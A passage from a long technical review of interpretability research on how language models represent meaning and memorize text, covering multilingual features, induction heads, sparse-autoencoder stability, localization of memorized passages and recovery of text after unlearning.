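These are selected cases, and the researchers estimate that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Broader tests support the same conclusion, however. When they compared paragraphs with their translations, the middle layers shared many features across languages, while the first and last layers were more specific to each language. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that this overlap grows with the length of the text. The last sentences of matching paragraphs overlapped more than the first sentences, while for unrelated paragraphs the reverse was true. One would expect this if the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text, but not if stray activations were inflating the overlap. *Tracing Multilingual Representations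 in LLMs* (2025) also found nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific processing in later layers, in models trained for the study on different mixtures of languages.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, for example by following A B C A B with C. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that some of these heads copy one token at a time, while others copy the meaning of a whole word.

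They identified the meaning-copying heads, which they call concept induction heads, by activation patching. A model might split "waxwing" into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers wrote a prompt with some random tokens followed by "waxwing", and then the same random tokens again, so that the model would be about to write "waxwing" a second time. They saved each head's output at that point, before the "w". They then ran a prompt in which the first half was different, so there was no "waxwing" to copy, and pasted in the saved output of one head. The head's score was

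average over words of [P(second token, with patch) − P(second token, without patch)]

A head that copied only the next token would make "w" more likely. If it also made "ax" more likely one step later, it had probably carried the whole word, "wax". The test for token induction heads used random tokens in place of words and measured the probability of the first one. The two tests' rankings of heads had little overlap in any of the four models.

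Token heads and concept heads also attend to different parts of a word. When Llama 2 7B is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window", the next token the model will write. Concept heads attend to "ane", the last token of the word, where earlier studies found that models gather information about a word's meaning.

Feucht and colleagues then switched off the highest-scoring heads in each ranking and gave the models lists of ten words to copy or transform. Without token heads, Llama 2 could no longer copy lists of nonsense tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms and antonyms. When concept heads were switched off instead, it could copy nonsense tokens but had trouble with translation, synonyms and antonyms. It could still copy ordinary English words in both cases, presumably because either set of heads can copy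 them. These opposite results are good evidence that the two sets of heads have different functions.

The results for whole sentences are more striking. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 2 to copy a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's *Pale Fire* with 32 token heads switched off. The model kept the meaning and most of the words but rearranged them. It wrote "many times" where Nabokov has "in many cases", and it dropped "not without pleasure". Llama 3 8B, treated in the same way, copied a four-line Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which people may read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

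Concept heads also carry meanings between languages. The researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama 2 was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and pasted them in while the model processed a prompt asking it to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child". Another group of heads changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

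All these experiments concern text in the prompt, such as the sentence from *Pale Fire*. The weights contain two procedures for copying, but this doesn't imply separate stores for the wording and the meaning of training texts. A model that recites a passage from training has no earlier copy in its prompt to attend to, so it may not separate the two procedures in the same way. "Concept" here also means a single word or name, rather than the idea of a paragraph. The separation was less clear in Pythia 6.9B, and weaker for single-token words.

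### Do features survive rewording?

Several studies in 2026 applied the rewording test to features. The most controlled, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), relies on the fact that Serbian uses both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a computer can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian in both alphabets, added paraphrases that native speakers had checked, and recorded which features were active in Gemma 3 27B at the end of each sentence. The overlap between two sentences is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in either.

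| What differs between the two sentences | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Alphabet only (Serbian) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English) | 0.63 |
| Language only (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, language and wording | 0.39 |
| Everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

If each sentence had 15 active features, an English paraphrase would share about 12 of them with the original, a Russian paraphrase about 8, and an unrelated Russian sentence 3 or 4. Shared meaning must account for most of the difference between the Russian paraphrase's overlap (0.39) and the unrelated sentence's (0.13), since the English original and its Russian paraphrase have nothing else in common. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) ran a similar test on Serbian and found that changing the alphabet reduced the overlap less than changing the words did. It argues that memorization can't explain the overlap, because a sentence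 in one alphabet and its paraphrase in the other are unlikely to have appeared together in training.

But a good part of the feature set changes with the wording, even when the meaning stays the same. Karne also tested individual features whose labels described a topic and which had responded both to an English sentence and to its Russian paraphrase. Depending on the layer, these features failed to respond to 7 to 15 percent of English paraphrases. In a late layer they missed 30 percent of the Serbian versions, and more of the Cyrillic ones than the Latin ones. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" did not respond to a sentence about a Polish skier when it was in Serbian Cyrillic. Serbian is much rarer than English or Russian on the web, and Cyrillic is probably the rarer of its two alphabets there. The pattern therefore suggests that a feature can respond to common ways of expressing a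 meaning and miss unusual ones, which a label based on the feature's strongest examples would not reveal.

Features can also respond to the same word when its meaning differs. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared the neurons active for "bank" in its financial sense with those active for a riverbank, and did the same for 407 ambiguous words. In all nine models they tested, the same word with two meanings produced more overlap than two words with the same meaning. In Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. In sparse autoencoders for two small models, between 18 and 36 percent of the features active on these words didn't distinguish the senses.

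Ait Hou and Hwa's most extreme example is a GPT-2 feature that responds about equally to both senses of 232 ambiguous words, including "church", "kick" and "cell". Its public label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", is plainly wrong, because the feature is active on 47.5 percent of inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form, but that also seems doubtful, because a feature active this often could reflect a broad grammatical category. They also found a small group of neurons, under 1 percent of the total, that distinguish senses. Switching off the neurons for one sense of a word made GPT-2 worse at predicting sentences that used that sense and had little effect on sentences that used the other. Some components therefore respond selectively to meaning, but they are easy to overlook among the many that respond to the word itself.

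Sometimes a feature disappears under paraphrase because of how the autoencoder works. Many autoencoders keep only a fixed number of features active. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that under paraphrase, common features in a GPT-2 autoencoder nearly always stayed active, while rare ones stayed active only 59 to 65 percent of the time. The rare features often sat just above the cutoff, where a slight change in wording let another feature displace them. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 features made the autoencoder's reconstructions more accurate but its rare features less stable. Changing the training objective recovered almost nine percentage points of stability. Some rare features may also be right to turn off, because they represent a particular word that the paraphrase removed. A feature's disappearance under paraphrase is therefore weak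 evidence that the model represents surface form.

Bolik and colleagues found that adding a compatible adjective to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", typically switched off between 20 and 60 percent of the features active on the noun, even though the noun kept its meaning. In the middle layers of the small Gemma model they studied most closely, about 60 percent of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used the information. Different autoencoders can also give different results for the same model. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared two autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. Their results matched on 93 percent of the code and mathematics tokens tested, but on only 29 percent of function words (words such as "the" and "of"). A feature for a function word could be necessary according to one autoencoder and redundant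 according to the other.

The features also leave part of the activation unexplained, the difference between x and x̂. Lindsey and colleagues add this difference back into their graphs as "error nodes", which they cannot interpret. It matters particularly for memorized text, because an autoencoder learns features that help reconstruct activations across a large body of text, and information that a model uses for a single passage would barely help with that. Such information could easily end up in the error nodes, so sparse autoencoders may make a network look more conceptual than it is.

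These problems affect anyone who uses features to measure meaning. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), for example, scores how well a paraphrase preserves a text's meaning by comparing the autoencoder features that the two versions activate in a separate model. Two versions could score high partly because they share words, and a faithful paraphrase could score lower because its rarer features fell just below a cutoff.

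## Do particular neurons, heads or layers hold memorized text?

Sparse autoencoders can miss information that a model uses for only one passage. Researchers looking for memorized text therefore usually start with an example the model has memorized and search for the neurons, attention heads or layers the model needs to reproduce it. They usually call this localization.

### Images with the wrong labels

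Some of the clearest experiments used image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" and "truck". In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10 percent of the training images a randomly chosen wrong label. If a picture of a cat was labeled "truck" and the network answers "truck", it must have memorized that example, because nothing in the picture suggests a truck.

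Maini and colleagues found evidence against the common belief that networks memorize mislabelled examples in their last few layers. They first replaced the weights of one layer in a trained network with that layer's weights from earlier in training. The networks kept giving the wrong labels even when the replacement weights came from before the 30th pass through the data, when the networks reproduced fewer than 20 percent of those labels. In a second experiment, the researchers reset one layer, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network went back to giving nearly all the wrong labels, although the retraining had included none of the mislabelled images. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to produce those labels.

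The researchers then looked at individual neurons. For each image, they switched off neurons one at a time, starting with the one that mattered most to that image and least to others, until the network's answer changed. On average, they had to switch off 5.1 neurons for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. These neurons were scattered over several layers in much the same way for both groups.

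The low count shows that the memorized answer is fragile, but not that about five neurons store each wrong label. Most of the network has learned to recognize cats, which works against the answer "truck", so a small disturbance might be enough to change the answer, no matter where the network stores the label.

Maini and colleagues also found that they could confine memorization to neurons chosen in advance. They kept some neurons active throughout training and gave each image a few extra neurons that were active only when that image came up. After training, they switched off all the extra neurons. On the image collection CIFAR-10, the network then reproduced only 3.1 percent of the wrong training labels, down from 99.3 percent, while accuracy on new images rose from 79.3 to 82.7 percent. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell by about nine points, and most of the images it now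 got wrong were ambiguous, unusual, or mislabelled in the original collection. Ordinary networks have no such reserved neurons, so this result doesn't show that their memories are normally separable.

Dankers (2025), in *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing*, applied similar methods to language models that classify text. Such a model might learn that "I love that you found a new job" expresses a negative feeling. Dankers found that memorization involved a range of layers and was intertwined with generalization.

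*Finding NeMo* (2024) found more localized memorization in diffusion models, which generate pictures from written prompts and sometimes reproduce a training picture. Its search method identified a median of 4 responsible neurons for prompts that reproduced a whole picture and 21 for prompts that reproduced only a template. Switching off those neurons made the pictures more varied and less like the originals, though they still matched their prompts. Switching off random neurons did not have this effect. This shows that a particular prompt needs those neurons to reproduce the training picture. A different prompt might still reproduce it without them, just as a treated language model could still continue the Shakespeare sonnet from a later line.

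### Planting a sentence and deleting a passage

Reciting a passage may require fifty correct tokens in a row, whereas a wrong label is a single choice among a few categories. Claims about where a language model stores a passage are also hard to check, because nobody knows the right answer. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) addressed this problem in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* by putting text into weights they had chosen.

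They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, which the models had not met in training. For each sentence they picked a random 0.1 or 1 percent of the MLP neurons and trained only the output weights of those neurons until the model knew the sentence. They then asked five localization methods to find the neurons. A method's score was its recall:

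recall = planted neurons found ÷ all planted neurons

The simplest method picks the neurons that contribute most strongly while the model processes the sentence. Another switches off each neuron in turn and records how much the error rises. A third, integrated gradients, adds up a neuron's estimated influence as its activation rises from zero to its normal value. Other researchers had already used this method to look for neurons that hold facts.

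The remaining two, slimming and hard concrete, come from work on making networks smaller. They learn a switch for every neuron by minimizing

error on the passage + λ × penalty for neurons left on

λ sets how strongly the method penalizes using more neurons. With hard concrete, the switches end up almost fully on or off.

In a second test, Chang and colleagues applied the methods to passages the models had memorized in ordinary training. They switched off the neurons a method chose for a passage, then measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly in that passage and in about 500 other memorized passages, given the correct tokens before each one. The results below are for Pythia 6.9B when each method could choose 0.5 percent of the neurons in a layer. The first column is for sentences planted in 0.1 percent of the neurons.

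| Method | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on target passage | Accuracy lost on other memorized passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete | 82.3% | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Slimming | 71.0% | 48.7 points | 11.3 points |
| Activation strength | 59.5% | 26.8 points | 8.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 39.6% | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

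All the methods did far better than chance, and the two pruning methods did best on both tests. Chang and colleagues think pruning did better because it considers many neurons together, while the other methods score each one separately. The effects of switching neurons off one by one did not reliably predict the effect of switching many off at once.

The figures are weaker evidence that memorized text has a precise location. When hard concrete was allowed to select five times as many neurons as the researchers had planted, only about one in six of its selections was correct. When it was limited to the number planted, it found 46 percent of them. Deletion was also imprecise, because removing the neurons for one passage lowered scores on the other passages by an average of 14.7 points and still left about 40 percent of the target's tokens correct.

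In GPT-2 XL, deleting the neurons for one postal address also made the model worse at other addresses, and similar confusion occurred among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The methods may have picked neurons for a kind of text rather than for one passage, or the model may use the same neurons for several related passages. Chang and colleagues also note that some web pages put famous quotations from different works side by side, so the model may have learned them together.

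Switching off 0.1 percent of the neurons in each of 47 layers of GPT-2 XL damaged the model's recall of a passage more than switching off the same total number in a single layer. The exception was a layer near the bottom, where switching off neurons damaged recall of all the passages. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* later re-tested removal methods from several groups, including Maini's and Chang's, and found that most had a trade-off between speed and effectiveness.

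A planted sentence is probably easier to find when it is planted alone and the model has nothing else to learn. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) set up a harder test by further training models with one and seven billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of invented people, including email addresses and driver's license numbers. The ordinary text could change any weight, but the details for each of six groups of people could change only a separate, randomly chosen 5 percent of the weights.

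The researchers then tried three existing methods for making a model forget and checked which weights each one changed. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight showed stronger signs of change than a randomly chosen other weight, so a score of 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three methods scored 0.515. A comparison method that could change only the planted weights scored 0.915.

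Judged only by the models' outputs, the best existing method did nearly as well as this informed one. A model can therefore stop producing information even when the editing method has mostly changed weights that didn't hold it. Boglioni and colleagues then briefly trained the treated models on other people's details and questioned them repeatedly. Forgotten email addresses came back least often in the model whose edits had targeted the planted weights, but for phone and license numbers, the best existing method prevented recovery equally well.

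The planted layout is artificial, since there is no reason to expect a normal model to store each person's details in a random 5 percent of its weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary memories may not be very local. Their experiment still gives reason to doubt the common argument that if changing certain weights removes a memory, those weights must have contained it.

### A low-layer head that attends to rare words

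Chang and colleagues searched only MLP neurons. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) compared attention heads and MLPs throughout GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 13,450 paragraphs from the Pile. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 paragraphs, which formed the memorized set. For 12,422 others, it got at most the first 10 of those tokens right.

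For each weight, they calculated the gradient, which is how fast the model's error on a paragraph changes as the weight changes. Gradients were larger overall for the unmemorized paragraphs, as one would expect where the model makes more errors. For the memorized ones, relatively more of the gradient was in the lower layers. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the abstract, main text and conclusion agree.)

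They next looked for weights that would disrupt the memorized paragraphs without affecting the rest. In simplified form, they adjusted the model to reduce

−(error on a memorized paragraph) + (change in predictions on unmemorized paragraphs)

The largest gradient was in head 2 of layer 1, in the weights that determine what information the head copies. The researchers tried changing only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients. Ten training steps on these weights removed more of the memorized text, and did less harm to other paragraphs, than ten steps on all the weights. Changing a random 0.1 percent did not work. Replacing a memorized continuation with a different one was harder than disrupting it.

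This result is useful for editing a model, but it is weaker evidence about where the text is stored than it seems. A large gradient means that the output is sensitive to a weight. If researchers pick the most sensitive weights and then find that changing them has a large effect, they have mostly confirmed that those weights are sensitive. The 0.1 percent could include weights that store the text or weights that the model uses to look it up.

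The head itself seems more likely to help look things up. It attends mainly to rare tokens, such as "Washington" and "Subscribe" in an advertisement for a political newsletter. Across paragraphs, the correlation between a token's frequency and the attention it received from this head was −0.97. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature for finding the rest. A rare word like "Washington" narrows down the possible paragraphs much more than "of" does. But they measured the correlation over all their paragraphs, most of which the model could not recite, so the head's attention to rare words isn't specific to memorized text.

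### Starting a recitation and continuing it

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, used the same model to test whether starting to recite and continuing to recite depend on the same components. They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model could complete perfectly, then shortened each prompt until the model stopped reproducing the passage. This identified the point where a single token determined whether the model produced the memorized text or something new.

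Many of the passages were short biographies. After a prompt about a South Korean fencer, for example, the memorized text continued with a full stop, but the model was more likely to produce "who". The researchers built one set of paired prompts around choices like this. In another set, they supplied either the memorized token or the one the model was more likely to produce, and compared the continuations.

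They then searched for circuits, which are small networks of connections between heads and MLPs that can do most of the work on a task. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m − b′) ÷ (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's performance, b is the whole model's performance on the original prompts, and b′ is its performance on the contrasting prompts. Circuits with at most 5 percent of the model's connections scored 0.85 or more. Circuits that could start a recitation could also continue it, but the reverse was not true. Circuits that blocked recitation also worked on code, emails and general web text, while circuits that caused it were more specific to one kind of text.

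The last result makes sense if different passages share some machinery for recitation but need different content. It doesn't show where that content is stored. This kind of analysis usually counts a whole MLP as one component, so a circuit with 5 percent of the connections could still include most of the model's MLP weights. The biographies are also a difficult case because the choice between a full stop and "who" after "South Korean fencer" may depend as much on a template shared by thousands of Wikipedia articles as on the memory of one article.

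### Attention in the upper layers

Other studies point instead to the deeper layers, those nearer the output. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) bypassed the attention heads in chosen layers of Pythia and GPT-Neo models while leaving the MLPs in place. Doing this in the deeper layers reduced memorization and preserved performance on other tasks. They concluded that memorization comes mainly from attention in those layers.

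*Guess or Recall?* offers a way to reconcile this with the low-layer findings. It trained small image-recognition networks on maps of how strongly each token attends to each earlier one in Pythia. If two groups of memorized passages involve different attention patterns, such a network should be able to tell them apart. The paper used F1 scores to compare 54 ways of grouping passages. An F1 score is high only if the network finds most members of a group and seldom includes others.

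The three categories of Prashanth and colleagues, plus a class for unmemorized text, scored 64.7 out of 100 on their worst class. The rare "recollected" passages were especially hard to distinguish. The best grouping had only three classes (unmemorized passages, guesses and recall) and scored 89.0 on its worst class. A guess was a passage whose continuation the model could largely predict from the prompt, for instance because the text repeated or counted upwards. Having fewer classes makes the task easier, but the gap remains after correcting for that, with scores of about 53 and 84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

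In Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, the attention patterns that identified guesses were strongest around layer 6. Those that identified recall were strongest in the last layer, where tokens attended to the few tokens just before them. The paper also found that 54 percent of the memorized examples that Stoehr and colleagues used were code, which is often predictable from its syntax. If this account is right, the low-layer results largely reflect guessing, whereas Menta and colleagues disrupted recall.

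The explanation is plausible, but the paper did not test it by disabling any part of the model. Its networks may also have detected kinds of text rather than ways of remembering it. For example, a repetitive passage produces diagonal lines on an attention map because the model is copying from the prompt, whether or not the passage was in the training data. This less easily explains how the networks separated recalled text from unmemorized text, although recalled passages could share some other regularity.

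Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, trained an on–off switch for each head to remove as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They did not first look for heads involved in memorization. In Pythia 2.8B, this removed 396 of the 1,024 heads. Perplexity on WikiText improved slightly, from 7.56 to 7.32, but the number of 32-token continuations the model could recite fell from 20,000 to 2,875. Training the switches on a different benchmark removed a different set of heads, which also reduced recitation substantially.

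Removing 396 heads at random left 4,326 recitations, and on a test with 50-token prompts and continuations, random removal left slightly fewer than targeted removal did. The chosen heads were therefore not much more important for recitation than any others. They stood out because the model could do without them on WikiText, while random removal raised perplexity to 18.30. (For GPT-2 XL the paper gives identical random-removal counts for two different numbers of heads, which looks like an error, so the Pythia results are a safer guide.)

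Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt, because the model must get every token right and the probabilities multiply. If pruning lowered the chance of getting each token right to 95 percent, the model would recite only 19 percent of 32-token passages perfectly, though a reader might hardly notice the change in its output. A small, general loss of precision can therefore cause a large drop in perfect recitations.

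Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro have some evidence that pruning affects memorized text more than other text. After pruning, the gap between the scores of the model's top two predictions fell from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorized text, but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on other text. However, the gap on other text was small to begin with, and the two sets of passages were not equally predictable. They describe their account of the mechanism as correlational.

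### Why the answers differ

Part of the disagreement arises because studies define memorization differently. A wrong label on a picture, a sentence from a newsletter advertisement and a passage of repetitive code may all meet some definition, but a network needs different things to produce each of them. Model size probably matters too. GPT-Neo 125M has about a hundredth of the parameters of Pythia 12B, and the text it memorizes includes a lot of web-page boilerplate.

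The studies also examined different components. Chang and colleagues considered only MLP neurons and found that some of them mattered. *Guess or Recall?* and the pruning study considered only attention and found that it mattered. These results don't conflict, because a model may need both to recite. The choice of method can also change the answer, even for a single model. In GPT-Neo, Stoehr and colleagues identified different components with activation patching than with gradients.

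A more basic problem is that a component where researchers see a signal may not store the text. In the made-up "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, switching off either the attention head or the neuron prevents the right answer, but only the neuron's weights link the phrase to its ending. The low-layer head in GPT-Neo may likewise help identify a paragraph, and the upper-layer heads in Pythia may help turn partial information into exact words. One way to separate these roles is to trace how the model recites individual tokens.

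### Scores on the four tests

The table applies three of the four tests of a claimed separation to the main candidates in language models.

| Candidate | More active on memorized text? | Needed for recitation? | Other abilities intact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons chosen by hard concrete (Chang and colleagues) | Not measured | Largely | Partly, with clear harm to other memorized passages |
| Head 2 in layer 1 (Stoehr and colleagues) | Prefers rare words in text of all kinds | Not established | Not established |
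| Upper-layer attention (Menta and colleagues; *Guess or Recall?*) | Distinctive patterns | Yes | Yes, on the tasks tested |
| Heads that WikiText doesn't need (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro) | Attention is more concentrated, but the comparison text was less predictable | Yes, but random heads matter about as much | Yes, on the benchmark used to choose them |

Upper-layer attention does best on the tests, but its scores combine two studies that used different methods. Every other candidate is clearly weak on at least one test. The evidence of a link to particular passages is strongest for the MLP neurons, because Chang and colleagues chose them separately for each passage and checked the effect on hundreds of other passages.

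The remaining test is whether a component still responds after the text is reworded. It is the most relevant test for telling wording from meaning, but these studies barely address it. Stoehr and colleagues replaced single tokens in their prompts with random ones, which sometimes disrupted recitation, but random tokens don't preserve meaning. Chang's experiment planted definitions, so a model that learned one might have stored its exact words, the fact it states (for example, that the Gamma variant is a variant of the coronavirus), or both. Finding the neurons where the definition was planted wouldn't show which of these the model stored. One could test this by asking the model about the Gamma variant in other words, with those neurons on and then off.

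## How does a model recite a passage, token by token?

A model recites a passage one token at a time, and some tokens depend more on memory of the passage than others. In the *Harry Potter* phrase "perfectly normal, thank you very much", English grammar doesn't require "thank" after "normal". But once the model has written "thank you very", it would probably write "much" even if it had never seen the book. So a model might store only the tokens it wouldn't otherwise predict, and fill in the rest from its general knowledge of the language.

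*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) makes the most detailed case for this view. It argues that recitation doesn't depend on dedicated weights, and that it will therefore be very difficult to remove memorized text from a good model without making the model worse. The paper's evidence that models partly reconstruct passages is fairly good, but its conclusion about removal is less secure.

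### A pair of models that differ by a few passages

Huang and colleagues made two copies of a partly trained Pythia model. They continued training both on the same data in the same order, except that they inserted new passages into one copy's data at regular intervals. The other copy, the control, shows what the model would have done without those passages. Counterfactual memorization relies on the same comparison, but this setup doesn't require training hundreds of models.

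The inserted passages came from 100 documents published after the Pile was collected, including BBC News reports, Wikipedia articles and computer code. To measure memorization, the researchers prompted the model with stretches of 8 to 64 tokens from a passage and recorded the longest run of correct tokens that followed.

After seeing a passage only once, in a batch of 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite at most about 12 tokens of it. Larger batches reduced that number, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. Reciting more took repeated exposure, though there is no single threshold for the number of repetitions. Of the Pile passages that this model had memorized, 94 percent occurred at least once in every 5 million training sequences, or about 20 times in the whole collection.

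The other 6 percent seemed to be passages the model had memorized from very few copies. The researchers read through them and found four patterns:

| Pattern | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Java code in which a "set" method follows the matching "get" method |
| Variation | 21% | A Bible verse that also exists with other spacing or punctuation |
| Induction | 17% | Rows of numbers that count upwards |
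| Composition | 8% | A list that gives each medical abbreviation and then its full name |

In some cases, the search for exact copies had missed near-copies. In others, the model could produce the text before training reached it. For example, an earlier checkpoint of Pythia could already expand "SGOT" to "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and continue with the next enzyme in the list.

### Better models memorize more

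The researchers then inserted the same passages after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 training steps. Models further along in training memorized longer stretches from the same number of exposures. A 2.8-billion-parameter model memorized more after 20 exposures than a 160-million-parameter model did after 40.

They repeated the experiment with the tokens of each passage in random order. With one exception, the models memorized the original passages better than the shuffled ones. This suggests that the models don't store passages as plain strings. If they did, order should hardly matter, and the odd token combinations in a shuffled passage might even make it easier to retrieve.

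We would expect this if a model stores only what it can't predict. Suppose it needs 4 bits to store each token of ordinary English and 10 bits for each shuffled token (figures invented for illustration). Then 12 tokens of English take 48 bits, and 5 shuffled tokens take 50. The model may have stored about the same amount of information in both cases, with its knowledge of English letting it recite more tokens from that information. Later versions also improved on shuffled text, so models seem to acquire some ability to store arbitrary strings.

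### Which tokens depend on the prompt?

To see where each recited token comes from, Huang and colleagues used activation patching. They replaced the residual stream at one prompt token and one layer with the stream from a random piece of text, and checked whether the model still wrote the memorized token. If p is the share of replacements at a given location after which it did, then

dependence on the prompt = 1 − lowest p at any location

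A score of 1 means that the token always changes when the researchers disturb some particular location. (The paper prints a maximum where this formula has a minimum, but it also gives the first recited token a score of 1 by definition, which requires the minimum.)

The Stanford AI Lab post applies this to the Dursleys. The word "thank" depended on the layer 9 state at "Dursley", which the researchers think carries features such as "characters related to Harry Potter". The word "much" depended only on "thank" and "very", which the model had just written, and not on any part of the prompt.

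The same pattern appeared in 50 passages inserted into the small model and in 50 that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized from the Pile. As a recitation went on, fewer tokens depended on the prompt. Many depended instead on nearby words, as grammar would suggest, for example an object on its verb or a closing bracket on the opening one. Where the text had no clear structure, tokens depended more on rare words in the prompt.

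The method disturbs one location at a time, so it probably underestimates how much the model relies on the prompt. "Dursley" and "Privet Drive" may each be enough to identify the book, so the model could still recognize it when only one of them is disturbed. A dependence on the middle layers also doesn't prove that the cue is abstract, because the state at "Dursley" may still carry the exact word.

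Rewording the prompt is a better test of whether its meaning triggers the recitation, and the results are mixed. The model produced the memorized ending when the prompt had the Weasleys "residing at four Privet Drive". But when they lived at "number four, Privet Drive", which is closer to the book, it wrote that they were "expecting their first child". It also gave the memorized ending when the Dursleys were "delighted to assert" something, but not when they were "glad to say" it. If meaning alone triggered the recitation, both versions of each prompt should have worked, and if wording alone did, the second Weasley prompt should have done better than the first. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that similar prompts don't always work, but report that related words succeed more often than random ones.

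### How much of the work do general components do?

Huang and colleagues used the paired models for a more direct test on 2,000 tokens from 120 memorized passages. The control model, which had not seen the passages, could already predict about a quarter of the tokens. For the rest, the researchers copied internal states into the control from the model that had seen the passages. States from a single layer could make the control write one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four in a row.

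They also asked whether the control's own MLPs could do the job if they received the right input. For each layer they calculated

R = (p_in − p_none) ÷ (p_out − p_none)

Here p is how often the control writes the memorized token. For p_out, the control receives the other model's MLP output. For p_in, it receives only the input to that MLP and processes it with its own weights. For p_none, it receives neither. If p_out, p_in and p_none were 60, 40 and 10 percent, R would be 0.6, meaning that an MLP that had never learned the passage would, given the same input, raise p by 60 percent as much as the other model's MLP output does.

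R was above 0.5 for most MLPs, and for most attention layers in a matching test. It fell to about 0.3 for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4, which the researchers think probably hold some of the memorized information. Other evidence also points to the lower layers. The high values elsewhere are less surprising given that the two models had been identical until shortly before, so most of their parts had little cause to diverge. The control's MLP also received its input from the other model's lower layers.

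In another experiment, the researchers froze the attention heads and trained only the MLPs. When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model learned to recite 40 tokens on average, about 80 percent as many as when all its weights could change. So the heads can often retrieve the information needed for a new passage using patterns learned from other text. This is consistent with the finding that bypassing upper-layer attention disrupts recitation, because a model can depend on a head that didn't have to be retrained. At one appearance in 50,000 examples, though, the model with frozen attention couldn't memorize passages at all.

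Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found a similar reliance on general computation in a much simpler task. They trained a four-layer transformer to add four-digit numbers and made 5 percent of the training answers wrong. For 3012 + 2473, for example, the data gave 7143 instead of 5485. The model first learned to answer even these sums correctly, and only later memorized the wrong answers.

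The model still calculated the correct sums after it had memorized wrong answers to them. Du and colleagues applied the model's output weights to its internal state just before the last layer to see what it would have answered at that point. The first digit was correct about 50 percent of the time and matched the memorized answer about 10 percent of the time. After the last layer, it was correct about 0 percent of the time and matched the memorized answer about 100 percent of the time. The model seems to have stored each wrong answer as a late correction to a sum it still worked out. A wrong digit is much less to remember than a paragraph, but the result shows that memorization can build on a general method even when the method's output differs from the memorized answer.

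### Text that comes back after unlearning

If several cues can start a recitation, blocking one prompt shouldn't be enough to remove a passage. Huang and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo 125M with three methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to get the passage wrong. The other two come from the search for memorized text: Stoehr's sparse fine-tuning changes the most sensitive weights, and Chang's hard concrete prunes neurons. For each passage, they then tried about 1,000 altered prompts, which started or stopped at a different point or replaced a word with a similar one. The table gives the average number of tokens, out of 50, that the treated model still recited.

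| Method | Original prompt | Best shifted prompt | Best reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages that the researchers could recover in full rose from 22 to 56 percent. Pruning held up better, but the pruned model often produced repetitive text.

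Taking the best of 1,000 prompts raises the scores somewhat, and some of the shifted prompts contained more of the passage, but neither explains the most striking case. After gradient ascent, the model could no longer complete a 64-digit hexadecimal code from its first eight digits. When the researchers removed five characters from the start of the prompt, the model produced all 56 remaining digits correctly.

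This example also limits the reconstruction theory. A model can produce "thank you very much" mostly through its general language ability. That ability hardly helps with such a code, because no rule of language determines the digits, so the model must have stored essentially all of them.

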